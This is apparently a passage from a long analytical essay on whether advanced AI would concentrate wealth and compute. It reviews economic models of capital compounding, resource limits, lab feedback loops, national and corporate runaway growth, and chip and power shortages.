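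Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to differ between investors, in which case inequality keeps rising. If one investor saves 90% of her income, another saves 50%, and both earn 5% a year, the first investor's wealth relative to the second's doubles about every 36 years. If full automation raises the return to 30%, the ratio doubles about every seven years. Trammell and Patel expect returns far above 5% once automation is complete.

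The thrifty investor in this example need not start out richer, so her advantage is that her wealth keeps growing faster. This advantage compounds in the strict sense only if being richer makes people save more, which has tended to be true in the past. Differences in risk-taking can also concentrate wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same assets, investors who follow something like the Kelly rule will eventually own nearly everything. The Kelly rule is to take the amount of risk that maximises the expected logarithm of one's wealth.

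Returns that rise with wealth are a clearer case of compounding. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel add that small savers usually can't invest in fast-growing companies that are still private. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in assets such as unpublished technology, which outsiders find hard to assess.

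The 19% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts all closely held companies, including ordinary family firms, and does not measure what their owners earn. In the June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell himself estimated that private companies make up well under 20% of the total value of US firms, leaving out tiny ones. He guessed that it would become easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole economy, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. If he is right, the gap in returns between rich and poor may shrink, but the gap in saving rates would remain.

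Taxes could stop the spiral, and Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide so that owners can't escape it by investing elsewhere. Albrecht replies that workers would pay for it as long as they still earn wages. If savers require a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax on capital income means machines must earn 10% before tax, so companies use fewer machines and wages fall. In an addition dated 3 January, Trammell and Patel discuss a flat tax on consumption, which would not discourage saving, with the proceeds shared equally. But if large investors earn higher returns, wealth still ends up completely concentrated under such a tax, so they think the tax burden has to rise with wealth.

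This argument depends on people keeping their property. Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he lists several premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Humans must continue to own most capital and make sensible investment decisions when AI systems can outthink them, and everyone must respect property claims of any size, including claims to whole galaxies. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the essay, expects AIs to end up owning nearly everything, because rapid progress keeps creating new kinds of capital and AIs will have better information about them. Patel later made the related point that whatever kind of agent most wants to accumulate, whether a person, a company or an AI, will eventually hold most of the resources. Capital ownership could then compound without today's rich ending up with most of the wealth.

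### Whether natural resources would stop it

Self-replicating factories can't multiply forever on a finite planet. Trammell and Patel reply that owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, much less than in the distant past, and that this share shows few signs of recovering. They cite Eden and Kuruc's *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024). An earlier version, *Marginal Benefits of Population* (2023), models an economy in which a larger population produces more inventions but leaves fewer resources per person. In it, Eden and Kuruc took the trend in resources' share of income as evidence that the world is not yet near the population at which income per person peaks.

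If a shortage of land, fuel or minerals were seriously holding back production, buyers would bid up the price and the owners' share of income would rise. Trammell and Patel therefore think that a binding shortage is probably a long way off. Today's share is good evidence about today's output, but it doesn't show how easily other inputs could replace resources if output were far larger. Suppose the supply of resources stays fixed at 5% of income to begin with, while all other inputs grow. The CES formula gives very different results depending on the elasticity between the two:

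| Elasticity between resources and other inputs | Resource share when other inputs grow 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% | none |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | none |
| 0.71 | 12% | 25% | 45% | about 1,800 times today's |
| 0.5 | 34% | 84% | 98% | 20 times today's |

All four economies start at 5%, so the current share can't distinguish them. The trend is better evidence, because other inputs have grown many times over without driving the share up. Trammell explains in the essay for Forethought that people develop substitutes when something becomes scarce enough, as they did when they moved from animal power to coal, oil, gas and solar energy, and when they learned to grow food on less land.

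But the world had decades or centuries to make each of those changes. If other inputs grow by 3% a year, a 100-fold increase takes about 156 years. At 30% a year, which full automation might bring, it takes about 18. Output could then reach even a distant limit within a generation, unless AI also speeds up the search for substitutes. Trammell and Patel presume that the resource share will eventually rise to 100%, as solar panels and robot factories fill the planet. In his later essay, Trammell includes natural resources among the goods that could come to dominate the economy, though he notes that mining is only 1.2% of American GDP.

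The 5% also leaves out most of what AI companies now have to wait for, such as power lines, gas turbines and chip factories. These are capital that somebody has to build, whereas natural resources are things like land, fuels and minerals. A shortage of such capital can last for years even if the raw materials are cheap. Patel observes that an H100 costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, although much better chips now exist. Its owner earns a scarcity rent, which is the extra income from an input whose supply cannot expand to meet demand. A company that already has chips can therefore profit from a shortage that slows the whole industry.

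A permanent limit on resources might not undo the concentration of wealth either. It would stop total wealth from growing and direct more income to the owners of land and minerals, but people who already held most of the capital could buy those resources in advance. Foreign investors already own about half of South Africa's natural resources, and Trammell and Patel warn that taxing resources alone would not be enough to contain inequality.

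### Owning shares and directing models

Trammell and Patel's argument covers wealth of every kind. An heir who owned a thousandth of every company on Earth would be enormously rich but have little say in what any AI model is trained to do. An owner can direct a company only with enough votes. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, who could have the company pay out its profits as dividends but would rather build more data centres.

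Trammell also points out in the same interview that a lab could be far ahead of its rivals and still have many small shareholders, if it were a public company. Its managers would then direct the most capable AI in the world without owning much of the company. So evidence that wealth is becoming more concentrated wouldn't show that control of frontier AI is, and spreading shares widely wouldn't necessarily spread control.

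Owning the leading lab may not be the best way to get rich from AI. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to people buying and selling goods, and little to the railways' engineers and owners. Imas similarly contrasts electricity, which mostly benefited its users, with social media, where the platforms kept the gains. He thinks much depends on open models, which anyone can download. If they stay six to nine months behind the frontier, everyone soon gets the capabilities the leader had.

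Wealth and power might also concentrate before machines can replace everyone. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes a "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or even one, hold most of the financial, informational and market power. The paper argues that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price towards zero, so a journalist or scientist earns little from a discovery. A company with enough money and market power can still profit, for example by turning the discovery into a product while keeping some details secret. This mechanism does not involve the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

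Vincent and colleagues argue that AI makes this worse because it makes it easier to extract value from anything public. They see no natural limit to the process, since combining two such companies makes them more powerful than they were separately. They propose that writers, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively with AI companies. But easy copying hurts large companies too. Vincent and colleagues note that AI labs train on the outputs of other labs' leading models, so a lab that has spent billions on a better model may not keep its advantage for long.

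## The case that a technical lead feeds itself

A technical lead could reinforce itself in two ways. One is the commercial loop from the first section, in which a company uses revenue from a better model to buy more compute. The other is a research loop, in which AI does part of the work of building better AI. The research loop can run inside a company that has not yet sold anything, whereas the commercial loop depends on prices and rivals.

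### Customers, revenue and compute

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide a lab's costs into training a general model, adapting it to particular uses and running it. The compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on compute for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year. Answering one more request costs very little by comparison.

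Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and each customer pays $100 a year more than it costs to serve them. After a year, a lab with 10 million customers breaks even, while a lab with 20 million has $1 billion left for its next model. Labs also benefit from economies of scope, since the same model can check computer code, edit a letter and plan a holiday, which spreads the training cost over many markets. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues, so a new lab has to pay more to hire them.

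These fixed costs could reduce the number of labs that survive. If labs together earn $12 billion more from customers than they spend serving them, and a competitive model costs $2 billion to train, the market can support six labs. If training costs then triple each year while that surplus doubles, the market can support four labs after one year and two or three after two. If the surplus also triples, it can still support six. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or the surplus will grow faster.

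A technical lead can shrink quickly. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding. When users compared answers from the best model and the fourth-best, they preferred the best one only about 58% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with interchangeable products undercut each other until they have nothing left to pay their fixed costs. At that point, a lab can win customers and still earn nothing to spend on compute, so its commercial success no longer helps it extend its lead.

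OpenAI nevertheless kept a large lead in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its being first. They also warn that digital platforms went through years of new entrants and heavy losses before a few survivors earned monopoly profits. But network effects are much weaker for AI models than they were for those platforms. A ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up, except that the lab can learn from what its users do.

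In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) makes the stronger claim that concentration is built into the technology. Moggi argues that progress through ever larger models favours firms with money, data and infrastructure, and that each investment makes the next one more productive. This explains well why few companies can compete at the frontier, but less well why one of them would pull away from the others, since they all have these advantages.

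### Models that lose value when rivals improve

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model the commercial loop mathematically. Each lab has a stock of capability K, and customers choose between labs according to capability and price. If all labs charge the same price, lab i's share of the market is

sᵢ = Kᵢ^θ / (sum of K^θ over all labs)

The exponent θ measures how strongly customers react to differences in quality, and the paper sets it at 2.5. If four labs are equally capable, each has 25% of the market. If one becomes 10% more capable than the others, its share rises to about 30%, and if it becomes twice as capable, to about 65%. Small differences in capability can therefore produce large differences in revenue.

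Capability also loses value when others improve. The model gives the yearly rate of loss as

δ = δ₀ + δ₁·g + δ₂·gap

Here δ₀ is ordinary depreciation of 8%, g is the growth of the technological frontier, and the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the lab's own. Because of the middle term, even a leader loses value if it stops improving. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

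The size of this effect is uncertain, because the paper's own estimates differ. For four labs, its formula δ₁ = 1 + θ(1 − 1/N) gives about 2.9, so with the frontier growing 10% a year, a leader that stopped investing would lose about 37% of its value in a year. In the paper's simulation, the loss is 23%, which corresponds to a δ₁ of 1.5. On either figure, a model is a poor store of wealth, and a lab can't rely on past success for long.

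The last term in the formula helps the leader. With δ₂ at 0.6, a lab whose best rival is 20% more capable loses an extra 11% of its value each year, which leaves it less revenue to catch up with. In one simulation, a single lab permanently raised its research spending by 50% of its revenue and took nearly the whole market within five years. But in another, labs that started with very different capabilities converged towards equality over ten years. In these simulations, only a lasting difference in investment gave one lab control.

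Adding data from users can reverse this result. A better model attracts more use, which gives the lab more data to train on. Zhang and Zhang divide the rate at which a lab turns use into training data by the rate at which the data go stale. When this ratio is below about 1.5, a lab that starts with 10% more data than its rivals loses the advantage over time. Above that, the advantage grows until the lab has a monopoly.

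The outcome therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. The researchers chose a baseline value of 1.2 because it lies below the threshold, but they expect labs to cross the threshold as they rely more on user feedback and synthetic data. Korinek and Vipra give two reasons for doubt: user data are not the main source of improvements, and if the benefit of extra data shrinks fast enough, collecting it can help the laggard more than the leader.

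The model also includes physical limits. As a lab's chips approach full use, the cost of serving another request rises steeply, and so does the price, which keeps prices above the running cost. A shortage of chips could therefore help labs earn the surplus that near-Bertrand competition would otherwise remove, although it also limits how many customers a lab with a better AI model can serve.

### AI that improves AI

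If a lab's own models help write its code and run its experiments, a better model speeds up work on the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and note that by late 2024 more than a quarter of new code at Google came from AI. They think it could let the leading lab keep extending its lead, provided that progress doesn't become harder too quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time" once AI systems fully automate AI research.

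The stronger version leaves out the proviso. Cunningham and colleagues work out when the loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself. They look at algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's basic performance about 700-fold. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or compute if

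a + b·c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of past algorithmic progress on the speed of further progress, and it is usually well below one because researchers find the easy ideas first. The factor b is how much a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability, and c is how much a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic research. With illustrative values of a = 0.4, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, a + bc is 0.8, and progress slows unless the lab adds people or chips. If AI becomes more useful in research and c rises to 0.8, the total is 1.04, and progress accelerates. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, since a or b may be too low.

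Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to sustain itself, a one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they put the corresponding figure at roughly 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, and it has been rising. By their calculation, then, AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet enough for progress to sustain itself. Engineers' own reports are weak evidence for such an important number, and whether scarce compute would limit this feedback is a separate dispute.

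Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. Like an epidemic, the research loop has a reproduction number:

R = χ·a / σ

In this formula, a is how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing and integration into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If one step of progress makes research 30% more productive, two thirds of that benefit reaches the next system, and each step makes the next one 25% harder, then R is 0.8 and the effect of any single improvement fades. If the whole benefit reached the next system, R would be 1.2 and improvements would build on one another.

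In this model, more compute or staff can speed up progress without changing R. Rapid progress therefore doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, and a loop may have crossed the threshold well before anyone notices. The time needed to build each new system also limits the speed. At an R of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an improvement can grow at most about 1.44-fold in a year, however much the lab spends. As the remaining ideas become harder to find, R can fall below one again, so a lead may feed itself for only a limited time.

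Labs also learn from each other, and Burtsev shows that this can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single lab is. If two identical labs each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and 0.4 from the other's, the improvements they share have an R of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the two labs accelerate together. Any difference between them has an R of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so it soon disappears and the race stays close. In this symmetric case, a gap widens only if a lab's R from its own work exceeds its R from its rival's work by more than 1.

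### Why accelerating growth widens a gap

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought applies the idea of a self-reinforcing lead to whole economies. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do both mental and physical work, to let a country turn output into more labour, and that labour into more output. He thinks growth would then speed up as the economy gets larger, though he notes that most economists don't expect a big acceleration.

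The simplest such case is the hyperbolic formula from the first section, under which a 2-to-1 lead grew to 6 to 1 in four years. Rewriting the formula shows why:

1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − k·t

The reciprocal of output falls by k every year, whatever the size of the country. If the leader's output starts at 2, the laggard's starts at 1, and k is 0.1, their reciprocals fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.6 in four years. The leader's output grows by a larger factor because subtracting the same amount from both reciprocals reduces the smaller one by a larger proportion.

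The laggard would take five years to reach the leader's starting size, and the leader stays five years ahead throughout. As growth speeds up, the same lead in years becomes a larger gap in size. In Davidson's less extreme example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times the size of the other's.

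### Four objections to outgrowing the world

Countries trade, so the size that matters may be that of a whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other three quarters traded with each other and not with the US, they would grow faster under the formula. With starting sizes of 3 and 1 and k = 0.1, the larger bloc would be 21 times the size of the US after three years. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

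Davidson thinks the leader in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and an eightfold rise in output relative to the rest of the world would give the US about 72% or China about two thirds. Britain's example is weak support, since it started from almost nothing and never came near half. The US and its allies already produce slightly more than half, so as a bloc they wouldn't need a comparable rise.

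No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips require machines and skills from many places. In Davidson's illustration, a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader's share would stay the same, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that lets it keep growing faster. But the leader might lose more than others. If it had 60% of world output and lost two thirds of that while the others lost half of theirs, it would be left with exactly half of world output and no advantage.

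Davidson takes the copying objection most seriously. The leader has to discover new technology, while others can buy it, take it apart, or train their own models on its outputs. He thinks even the graph in OpenAI's o1 announcement, which showed how performance improved with more computation, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Physical production would spread technology too. American AI might teach workers in German factories to build robots, and those robots would build the next generation there.

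The effect of copying depends on its speed. In the example above, suppose the laggard also gains output each year equal to 20% of the difference between the two countries' outputs, and the leader loses nothing.

| Year | Leader | Laggard without copying | Ratio | Laggard with copying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
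| 3 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

Copying narrows the gap at first, but the gap starts to widen again once the laggard's own growth rate passes 20%. If growth keeps accelerating, copying at a constant rate only delays the leader pulling away. To keep up, the laggard would have to copy faster and faster, which is plausible if it also has powerful AI to do the copying, but much less so if it depends on human engineers.

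To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad. Each sale raises the country's output but lowers its future share of world output, so a country that only wants to be rich will allow the sales. Davidson thinks two groups might block them anyway: a small group that has seized power in a coup, and an American-led alliance that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries and has already restricted exports of AI chips.

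He also asks whether fear of the precedent would stop a coalition from forming. If 51 of 100 equal owners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Expecting this, the 51 might decide not to start. But a government can stop part of its country from splitting off, and allies who share an ideology may trust each other not to split off.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He is unsure whether it would make that effort. So in this argument the lead wouldn't fully sustain itself, because a government would have to keep protecting it.

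A leader could also try to make a temporary advantage permanent by taking resources in space. Without new resources, it would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them, even after everyone has the same technology.

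### One company against everyone

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the world, and finds it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else, then using its lead to buy most of the world's AI compute, since better algorithms would let it earn more from each chip. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals.

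It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth, far too much to buy. But if the company acquired $1 trillion of equipment that could build copies of itself, and the total doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson himself estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion becomes only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and reaching $400 trillion takes more than eight years.

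He later added that he found the scenario more plausible because the relevant moment comes after a burst of rapid improvement in AI software, when the company's AI would be much more capable. A company also has an advantage over a country because it can refuse any sale that would help others copy it. But the plan depends on governments standing aside while a private firm builds industrial power on a scale that could give it military power, and they would have strong reasons to intervene.

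### Whether the leader or the laggard tries harder

The loops describe what a lead makes possible, but companies also decide how hard to compete. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993), two firms continuously choose their effort while chance also affects who is ahead. The gap between them tends to move in the direction that gives them the highest combined payoff, meaning profits minus the cost of effort.

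A leader has more at stake than its rival exactly when the two firms together earn more with a gap between them than when they are level. Suppose level firms earn 5 each, while a firm one step ahead earns 12 and its rival earns 1. The leader would lose 7 if the rival caught up, and the rival would gain only 4, so the leader has more reason to work hard. If the leader earned 8 instead of 12, it would lose 3 and the rival would still gain 4.

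When AI labs' models are nearly interchangeable and prices barely cover running costs, the labs earn almost nothing. A clear leader could charge more, so the labs' combined profits would probably rise if one pulled away. Although the price war weakens the commercial loop, it therefore also gives the leader a strong motive to stay ahead.

Costs can also favour the laggard. In simulations, Budd and colleagues found that how hard each firm works and how the gap changes can reinforce each other, so that the laggard works harder even when every other effect favours the leader. So the theory doesn't predict that a gap will always widen, even between two firms that start with equal abilities.

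Leads can also grow when nobody changes their spending. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed research budgets that choose between two methods. If both choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same, so the laggard must choose the other method to catch up, even if it is less likely to work. Suppose the better method works 50% of the time and the other 45%. If the leader uses the better one and the laggard the other, the gap widens with a probability of 27.5% and narrows with a probability of 22.5%.

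Cabral's result applies when the two methods are almost equally promising and the leader is well ahead. If one method is much better, both firms use it. The result also assumes only two competitors, and frontier AI has several. Cabral compares the problem to sailing, where the leader of a two-boat race can stay ahead by copying the other boat's course. With more boats the best strategy is much less clear, because copying one rival leaves the others free to try something else.

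## The case that physical inputs set the limit

A lab that earns more revenue or finds a better algorithm still needs chips, a finished building, and enough electricity to run its models. On the third view, even the richest lab ends up waiting for these. The argument is strong on how much compute the leading labs can have, but weaker on what share of the world's compute one of them can take.

### The weakest input

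The simplest version of the argument treats usable compute as the smallest of the amounts that each input allows:

usable compute = min(chips, memory, buildings, electricity)

Suppose a company has enough chips for 150 units of compute, memory for 130, buildings for 120 and electricity for 100. It can use 100 units. If it doubles its chip order, it can still use only 100, and the extra chips sit idle. If it gets 20% more electricity, it can use 120, and beyond that it also needs more buildings. This is the CES formula with an elasticity of substitution of zero. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited growth in one of two equally weighted inputs could still double output, but at zero it adds nothing.

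According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), TSMC sizes its packaging lines, which join processors to memory, to match the number of silicon wafers it can process, since extra lines would have nothing to package.

The limiting input can also depend on what the compute is used for. To answer a request, a rack of chips has to do calculations and move data out of memory, and if it can do both at once, the slower job sets the time. In an idealised example with a large open model, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that memory speed is the limit when fewer than about 870 people use a rack at once, and processor speed is the limit when more do. Processing capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year and memory speed about 4.1-fold, so over several years the world's capacity to answer requests grows about 3.4-fold a year, the pace of the slower-growing input.

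A calculator on a Stanford course page applies the same rule to growth rates. Its default settings assume that chip production grows 45% a year, networking 35%, memory speed 28% and electricity 15%, so usable compute grows 15%. The page describes the calculator as a teaching toy, and its answer is right only if electricity is already the scarcest input. If only chips and electricity mattered and there were twice as much power as the chips needed, chips would stay the limit for another three years. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so the 15% figure is far below recent growth.

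### Who profits from a shortage

When a buyer needs every input, the owner of the scarcest one can charge up to the value of the whole bundle minus the cost of the other inputs. Say a unit of compute earns 10 a year and the chips, memory and building cost 5. A lab would pay up to 5 for the electricity connection, even if providing it costs the owner only 2. The other 3 is a scarcity rent. Once there are more connections than chips to use them, the price of a connection falls back towards 2, and the chip makers can raise their prices.

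Some of these rents are visible in prices. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reported in spring 2026 that renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier, a 48% rise that improvements in the chips don't explain. Nvidia's gross margin is about 70%, though part of that reflects the quality of its chips and software. Suppliers further back in the supply chain may also earn rents, since *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that markets become more concentrated towards the raw inputs.

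This weakens the loop in which revenue from a better model funds the next one, because part of the lab's extra revenue goes to whoever owns the scarce input. Labs that own almost no hardware lose the most. Owners of chips and powered sites gain from the same shortage, which supports the view that capital compounds.

### Money arrives before the buildings

Labs have been able to raise money much faster than anyone can build chips and data centres. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans for the project, many of them arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. About $34.5 billion was for Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. The lenders will release the chip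 money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive.

The loans were this easy to get partly because Google and Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, promised to cover some of the losses if the payments stop. Lenders without Broadcom's guarantee, who are also repaid last, charged 8.5% interest, while most lenders with it charged 5.75%. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also shows the five American hyperscalers on course to spend more on investment than their businesses bring in by late 2026. Finance could therefore become a limit later, and Epoch AI claims only that it isn't one in the near term.

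Physical capacity takes longer to build. TSMC has to add factory space before it can install more machines, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in a project's scale adds to the time needed to finish it. Investors also want to see what one generation of data centres earns before they pay for a much larger one.

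Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes most of this. In Patel's interview *Jensen Huang*, he said that no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years, because suppliers rush to fix whatever is scarcest. He gave the example of TSMC's packaging, the main shortage until suppliers doubled capacity several times. He was more worried about energy, which he said takes a long time, and about plumbers and electricians. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, warns that Huang has a product to sell and has been an unreliable narrator. Even if Huang is right, two years is a long wait in AI, because a lab that planned to quadruple its compute every year would expect 16 times as much by then.

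The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is closer to Huang's view. It judges that compute per frontier model could keep growing at its current rate until about 2030 without hitting a fundamental limit in chip manufacturing or energy, and notes that experts disagree about what happens after that. Buyers can still face shortages in the meantime. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though hyperscalers were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year.

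The limit would matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly. Burtsev supposes that going from AGI to superintelligence takes 100 times as much compute and, for illustration, that physical capacity grows by 25% a year. A developer that reached AGI with eight times the compute it needed would still have to wait more than ten years for the rest of the compute, however fast its software improved. If capacity instead kept tripling every year, the full hundredfold increase would take a little over four years.

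### How the leading labs run out of room

Frontier labs have so far grown faster than the industry that supplies them, which they could do only by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's essay of May 2026 asks how long that can last. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The essay's naive illustration, in which they start at 20% and quadruple yearly while the world triples, works out like this:

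share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

| Year | World's compute | The two labs' compute | Their share | Their share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |

The last column, which ignores chip retirement, shows the problem earlier than the share does. In the fifth year the two labs must get 95% of the compute the world adds, and in the sixth they would need more than 100%.

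To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the whole industry to quadruple. Epoch AI calculates that spending on chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, even though each dollar buys more compute over time. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. In 2025 the world's new compute grew 2.7-fold while hyperscalers raised their spending by 70%, so a dollar bought roughly 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. At that rate of improvement, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, reaching about $16 trillion in 2030. World output is a little over $100 trillion, so this would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

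Later figures suggest a shorter timetable. Epoch AI now estimates that additions to the world's AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total slowed to that pace and the two labs kept quadrupling their compute each year, they would hold 82% of the total in three years. By November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Epoch AI warns that it has too little data to establish a firm trend, and that it may be very expensive for the labs to keep raising their share of computing capacity, since other companies hold much of it on long contracts. It does not predict that progress will stop when the labs can no longer raise their share. The industry can keep adding chips with flat spending, each generation of chips will be better, and labs can keep training new models with the compute they have.

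The projection is good evidence that growth has a limit, but it is a poor argument against concentration. It shows two companies acquiring more than four fifths of the world's AI compute before the limit affects them at all. It also treats the two companies as one block, although either can still grow at the other's expense once they can no longer grow at everyone else's.

### From a fixed total to a fixed share

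Suppose the supply of powered sites is fixed, and two labs spend their whole budgets on them at auction. The price settles where their combined budgets buy all the sites, so each lab's share of the sites equals its share of the money.

| Situation | Leader's units | Rival's units | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets of 200 and 100, sites go to the highest bidders | 67 | 33 | 3 |
| Leader's budget doubles to 400, same auction | 80 | 20 | 5 |
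| Leader's budget doubles, but builders can add sites at the old price | 133 | 33 | 3 |
| Equal rationing, whatever the budgets | 50 | 50 | up to 2 |

The shortage does hold the leader back, since it spends twice as much as before and gets only 20% more compute. Most of its extra money goes to the site owners as scarcity rent. But its rival, whose spending is unchanged, loses 40% of its compute, so the ratio between them goes from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. The ratio would also be 4 to 1 if builders could add sites freely. So in this auction the shortage neither prevents concentration nor adds to it, but it means that any compute the leader gains is taken from the rival. Under equal rationing, the leader's extra money buys no additional compute.

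A shortage of sites can hurt a rival more if the leader buys sites to stop the rival from getting them. Avenel and Christin (2011), in *Equilibrium strategic overbuying*, model two firms that buy an input from the same supplier. A firm may buy more of the input when the supplier is short of capacity than when it isn't, to shut its competitor out of the final market. It may even throw some of the input away.

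*Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2007) finds that capacity can become more concentrated when it is less scarce. In its model, identical firms first compete for a fixed amount of capacity, which goes to whoever values it most, and then compete to sell their output. Each extra unit costs a firm more to produce than the last, so spreading production evenly is cheapest. If capacity is scarce enough, the firms split it equally. If there is more of it, one firm buys far more than it uses, because leaving some idle keeps prices up.

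A two-firm example shows the switch from equal to unequal shares. Suppose the selling price is 12 − Q, where Q is total output, and producing q costs a firm q²/2. If total capacity is 5.6 or less, each firm takes half and uses all of it. Just above 5.6, one firm takes 2 and the other takes the remaining 3.6 but uses only about 3.3. Total output falls from 5.6 to about 5.3, even though capacity has grown. Eső and colleagues compare this with De Beers, which bought up uncut diamonds to support their price, and with British petrol companies that bought filling stations and filled the tanks with concrete.

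If the model applied directly to AI, the current shortage would keep labs equal, and hoarding would start when the shortage eased. But labs aren't identical, and their budgets differ greatly. The model also assumes that firms become less efficient as they grow, whereas a lab with a bigger AI model may win more customers at little extra cost. Idle chips are also worse to hoard than diamonds because they lose so much of their value every year. SpaceX leased a whole data centre to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year when it could have withheld it.

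### How suppliers divide what there is

Huang says Nvidia never sells its chips to the highest bidder, because customers need to be able to depend on the price they were quoted. Customers place orders at a set price and Nvidia fills them in order of arrival, though it may serve someone else first if a customer's data centre isn't ready.

A queue like this limits what a sudden increase in a lab's budget can buy, so it protects smaller customers that ordered early. But it doesn't limit the size of an order, so a company that can raise $50 billion in a few months can reserve more places. Under the rule about unfinished data centres, a company with powered sites also gets chips sooner. Competition then shifts from chips to sites, which owners can sell to the highest bidder.

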